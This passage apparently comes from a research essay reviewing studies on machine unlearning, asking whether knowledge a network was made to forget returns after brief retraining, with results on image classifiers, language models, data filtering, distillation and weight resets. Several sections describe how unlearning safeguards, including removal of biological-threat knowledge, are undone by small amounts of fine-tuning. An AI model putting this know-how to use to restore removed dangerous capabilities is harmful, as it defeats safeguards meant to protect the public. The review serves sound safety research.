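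Triantafillou and colleagues point out that which model to compare with depends on whether the trainer wanted to remove a single answer or a whole topic. They admit that some general abilities have no obvious comparison. For example, a network can learn to detect edges from almost any photograph, so there is no particular set of photographs to leave out of training.

### How much comes back

*From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, reports the clearest experiment with a proper comparison. They trained image classifiers and then had them unlearn a set of unusual photographs, such as odd-looking aeroplanes. Unusual examples are the ones a network has to memorize, so they are this field's closest equivalent to the stored "24". After unlearning, the networks got about 50% of these photographs right, the same as a network trained without them.

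The experimenters then trained the unlearned networks a little more, using only the other photographs. Accuracy on the forgotten photographs rose to nearly 100% for many of the methods. The network that had never seen them stayed at 50%, so the extra training can't have taught the labels. This gap did not appear when the forgotten photographs were typical ones.

Deeb and Roger found much the same with facts that language models had learned in pretraining, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They chose facts that reveal little about one another, since knowing when one organisation was founded doesn't help date another. They had a model unlearn all of the facts, then retrained it on some of them. On the rest, it recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy. The questions were multiple choice, but guessing would have scored far lower. Facts that a model had learned recently, in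 a short extra round of training, were harder to recover. Experiments that plant facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

People show a similar effect. In experiments on directed forgetting, participants study a list of words and are then told to forget it and learn another. They later recall fewer words from the first list than participants who weren't told to forget it. In *The Two Faces of Memory Retrieval* (2010), Bäuml and Samenieh found that recalling some of the words people had tried to forget helped them recall the others. When people had tried to remember the words, recalling some made the others harder to recall.

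The most dramatic recovery in a language model comes from Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They put Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, through 100 rounds of gradient ascent on scientific abstracts and computer code. Its accuracy on this material fell from 78.90% to 0, and brief retraining brought it back to 78.21%. They also varied the text used for retraining and its amount, relative to the size of the forgotten set:

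| Text used for retraining | 10% as much | 30% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forgotten text itself | 67.3% | 75.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| Similar text the model was meant to keep | 0.1% | 11.2% | 45.2% | 75.9% |
| Unrelated text | 0.0% | 6.5% | 38.8% | 65.7% |

Even unrelated text brought back most of the score, but I doubt this shows that the model had the forgotten passages stored all along. Gradient ascent had wrecked its ability to handle text of any kind. In a run with a slightly lower learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, accuracy on text the model was meant to keep fell from 65.5% to 6.2%. Much of what returned may have been the general ability to predict English and code, which a model that had never seen these passages would also have. Xu and colleagues measure recovery against the original model, so their results can't separate this general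 ability from memory of the passages.

Their distinction between kinds of loss is still useful. They call a loss reversible if brief retraining nearly restores the original score, and catastrophic if the model also loses what it was meant to keep. With a learning rate five times higher, the loss became irreversible, and accuracy on the forgotten text recovered only to 2.1%. But the model had lost that text because it had lost nearly everything. Accuracy on the text it was meant to keep recovered only to 1.8%, and its score on grade-school mathematics stayed at zero.

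A trainer wants the loss to be irreversible and to leave the rest of the model intact. Xu and colleagues came closest with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9% to 37.8% and recovered to only 46.9% after retraining, while accuracy on other text ended 7 points below where it began. They call the loss "seemingly" irreversible. The caution is justified because this retraining included none of the forgotten text. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forgotten text was enough to restore performance.

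Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested six unlearning methods on three models in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* and reached a similar conclusion. Either the knowledge was recoverable or the model's general abilities collapsed, with only a narrow and unstable range in between. Without changing the weights, they recovered on average 51% of the forgotten answers about news stories and 31% about the Harry Potter books. They made several attempts at each question, so some successes could be lucky guesses.

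Later evidence suggests that the knowledge stays in a model's earlier layers. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught models facts about invented authors in one of five languages, then had them unlearn the facts about a few of those authors. Unlearning mainly changed the later layers, which turn internal states into words of a particular language, and left the earlier layers, which the languages share, largely intact. Without retraining the models, they recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model.

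Their main unlearning method trained the models to prefer "I don't know" to the right answer, so it isn't very surprising that the models retained the answers. But *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 methods of several kinds and also found that unlearned models kept the target facts in their middle layers and could still give the answers in other words.

### Models that never had the knowledge

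In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by filtering documents related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, and the strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. The resulting models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about the subject. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, typically failed within a few hundred steps.

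The filtered models did about as well as an ordinary one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. They could also still answer questions about the missing subject when given the relevant passage, so they didn't need to have memorized this information to read and use it. Similarly, models that keep their facts in a database lost facts without losing much else.

Filtering works only if the trainer knows what to remove before training begins. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked for a way to get the same result after training. In one experiment, they trained a small model on all four arithmetic operations and another on only addition and subtraction. They then trained the first model to imitate the second until their outputs matched almost perfectly and the first no longer seemed able to multiply or divide. When they then taught both models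 to multiply and divide, the first learned much faster.

This is strong evidence that a model's answers can't show whether knowledge is gone. The two models behaved almost identically, but one still had most of what it needed to multiply.

Lee and colleagues then tried distillation, which means training one model to copy another's outputs. A new network with random weights, trained to copy the model that could only add and subtract, was about as slow to learn multiplication as that model. Distillation also worked, though less well, when the new network copied a model that had unlearned multiplication by an ordinary method. The new network learned multiplication far more slowly than the model it copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on multiplication.

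The copies could still add and subtract, so that skill didn't depend on the multiplication hidden in the original model. How well they kept it depended on the unlearning method. The model being copied still got 80% of the additions and subtractions right after the best method, but only 62% after another.

Training a new network takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried partly scrambling the unlearned model's weights and then repairing it by distillation. At the method's strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it took 60 to 80% as much computation.

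### Cues that a network keeps without using

The Whac-A-Mole experiments dealt with cues such as the background of a photograph. A network can store such a cue, or the genuine feature that competes with it, without relying on what it has stored. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied networks that had learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds using pictures in which most of the waterbirds appeared over water. The networks relied heavily on the background and classified only about 75% of pictures correctly in the group where they did worst. Kirichenko and colleagues then retrained only the last layer of each network on a small set of pictures in which the background did not predict the type of bird. This raised worst-group accuracy to about 93%.

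The networks could therefore already recognize the birds, but their last layer gave too much weight to the background. They may have learned the useful features before this task, when they trained on a large general collection of photographs. Either way, much of the improvement came from relying more on an ability they already had, as one would expect if suppression hides knowledge. Refitting the last layer also left the background features in place, so another refitting could make the networks rely on them again.

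In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) studied models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, a word such as "not" often appears when the sentences contradict each other, so a model can guess from that word alone. Several training methods discourage this, for example by giving less weight to examples that a model could solve from that cue alone. Mendelson and Belinkov found that the more strongly a method discouraged using the cue, the more easily a simple classifier could read it from the model's internal states.

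SART, which gives less weight to shortcut examples, uses the same idea. The trained model's high accuracy on problems where the shortcut fails shows that it had mostly stopped using the shortcut, but Mendelson and Belinkov's results suggest that the model may still have been able to detect the shortcut.

### Forgetting that is meant to be temporary

Suppressed knowledge usually returns unless the trainer badly damages the model or starts again with a new one. This may not matter for general competence. If the model became better at reasoning, some of its improvement should remain after its old habits return, but an improvement that came only from changed habits should disappear.

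The nearest evidence comes from experiments that make networks forget and then relearn the same material. In *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers, reset the later layers to random values, retrained the classifiers on the same pictures, and repeated this several times. They chose the later layers because earlier research suggested that networks memorize difficult examples mostly there. These networks recognized new pictures better than networks trained for as long without resets.

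That improvement survived the return of the knowledge, since each network was retrained on the full training set after every reset. Zhou and colleagues think that repeated relearning favours features that are useful every time and eliminates those that depended on one accidental solution. But a reset removes useful weights along with memorized answers, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing the memorized answers.

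*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) applied resets to agents that learn games and simulated movements. Such agents can train so heavily on their first few experiences that they learn poorly from later ones. Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset part or all of the agent's network but kept its record of past experience. Scores dropped after each reset, recovered quickly, and often ended higher than without resets. In one test, an agent that had trained too heavily kept doing badly, while a new agent learned well from the experience the first had collected.

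After a reset, the agents learned again from their recorded experience but didn't regain the habits they had formed from its earliest part. By then, that early part made up only a small share of the record, so the new network didn't overfit to it again. By contrast, a child who spends a month adding sixes and then returns to the same flashcards might well fall back into the old habit, because the flashcards haven't changed.

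An agent may also improve after a reset because it has regained the ability to learn, which has little to do with shortcuts. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, found that networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. Continually resetting a few little-used units prevented this.

In *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023) repeatedly reset a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. They reset all of them every 1,000 steps during pretraining on English, so the rest of the network had to learn to work with embeddings that kept changing. After pretraining, the model scored 85.1 on an English test, compared with 86.1 for an ordinary model, so it had recovered nearly all of what the resets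 removed.

The benefit appeared when both models had to learn other languages from only 5 million tokens of text. The model trained with resets averaged 62.7 and the ordinary one 53.3. But learning a new language meant replacing the English embeddings again, so this result doesn't show whether the benefit would hold while the old knowledge was in place.

*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing that. A model can work out how a word behaves from the sentences around it, or it can remember this from training. The first method also works for words the model has never seen. In the paper's experiments, models learned the first method early in training, then lost it as they memorized the common words. The small network that learned rules from pairs of numbers declined in the same way.

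Resetting the embeddings throughout training preserved the model's ability to work out words from context, but it also kept the model from memorizing words. So Anand and colleagues used resets only in the first part of training. The model then memorized the common words but kept its ability to work out rare and new ones from context, which memorization would normally have displaced.

I think this is the best evidence that temporary suppression can have a lasting benefit. It also suggests that timing matters, since the model could learn the method before it could memorize. But the clearest results come from small models on artificial tasks, and the skill they tested was handling unfamiliar words, which is very different from solving mathematics problems. The resets also blocked all memory for words. Blocking recall of particular answers in a model that has finished pretraining is different,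 because that model has been memorizing from the start.

### Restoring answers in mathematics

Xu and colleagues report one set of results that bears directly on mathematics, although they were studying unlearning and not reasoning. They had Qwen2.5-7B unlearn mathematics problems with negative preference optimization, the method that FARL adapts, and then retrained it on the same problems. They tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the easier GSM8K:

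| | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.0% | 80.1% |
| Lower learning rate: after unlearning | 21.5% | 74.1% |
| Lower learning rate: after relearning | 4.7% | 82.6% |
| Higher learning rate: after unlearning | 24.1% | 71.8% |
| Higher learning rate: after relearning | 16.5% | 75.7% |

Unlearning more than doubled the score on the harder problems. At the lower learning rate, the score fell below where it started when the model relearned the material. At the higher rate, about half of the gain remained. These results would fit a change in the model's habits at the lower rate and a partly lasting gain at the higher rate.

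However, a model that solves 80% of grade-school problems should get more than 9% on MATH, so the original score probably reflects a problem with how it formatted its answers. Unlearning may have changed that format rather than the model's mathematical ability. GSM8K scores moved in the opposite direction, falling after unlearning and rising after relearning. The other two unlearning methods reduced both scores to almost zero at these settings.

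In some of the experiments with Yi-6B, relearning raised accuracy on the forgotten text to as much as 83.8%, above the original model's 78.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning can improve a model's internal representations, but the extra training on that text is a simpler explanation. They don't report what the same training would have done for the original model. Accuracy on other text rose by only 0.1 points in the best case, and the score on GSM8K by about one.

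Nobody seems to have restored the answers to a model trained with FARL or a similar method and then tested it on new problems. FARL makes an immediate answer less likely, and the relearning studies suggest that such a change would be easy to reverse. It is unknown whether the improvement on other subjects would survive the reversal. That improvement was only 1.2 percentage points, and a further round of training could easily move the score by that much in either direction.
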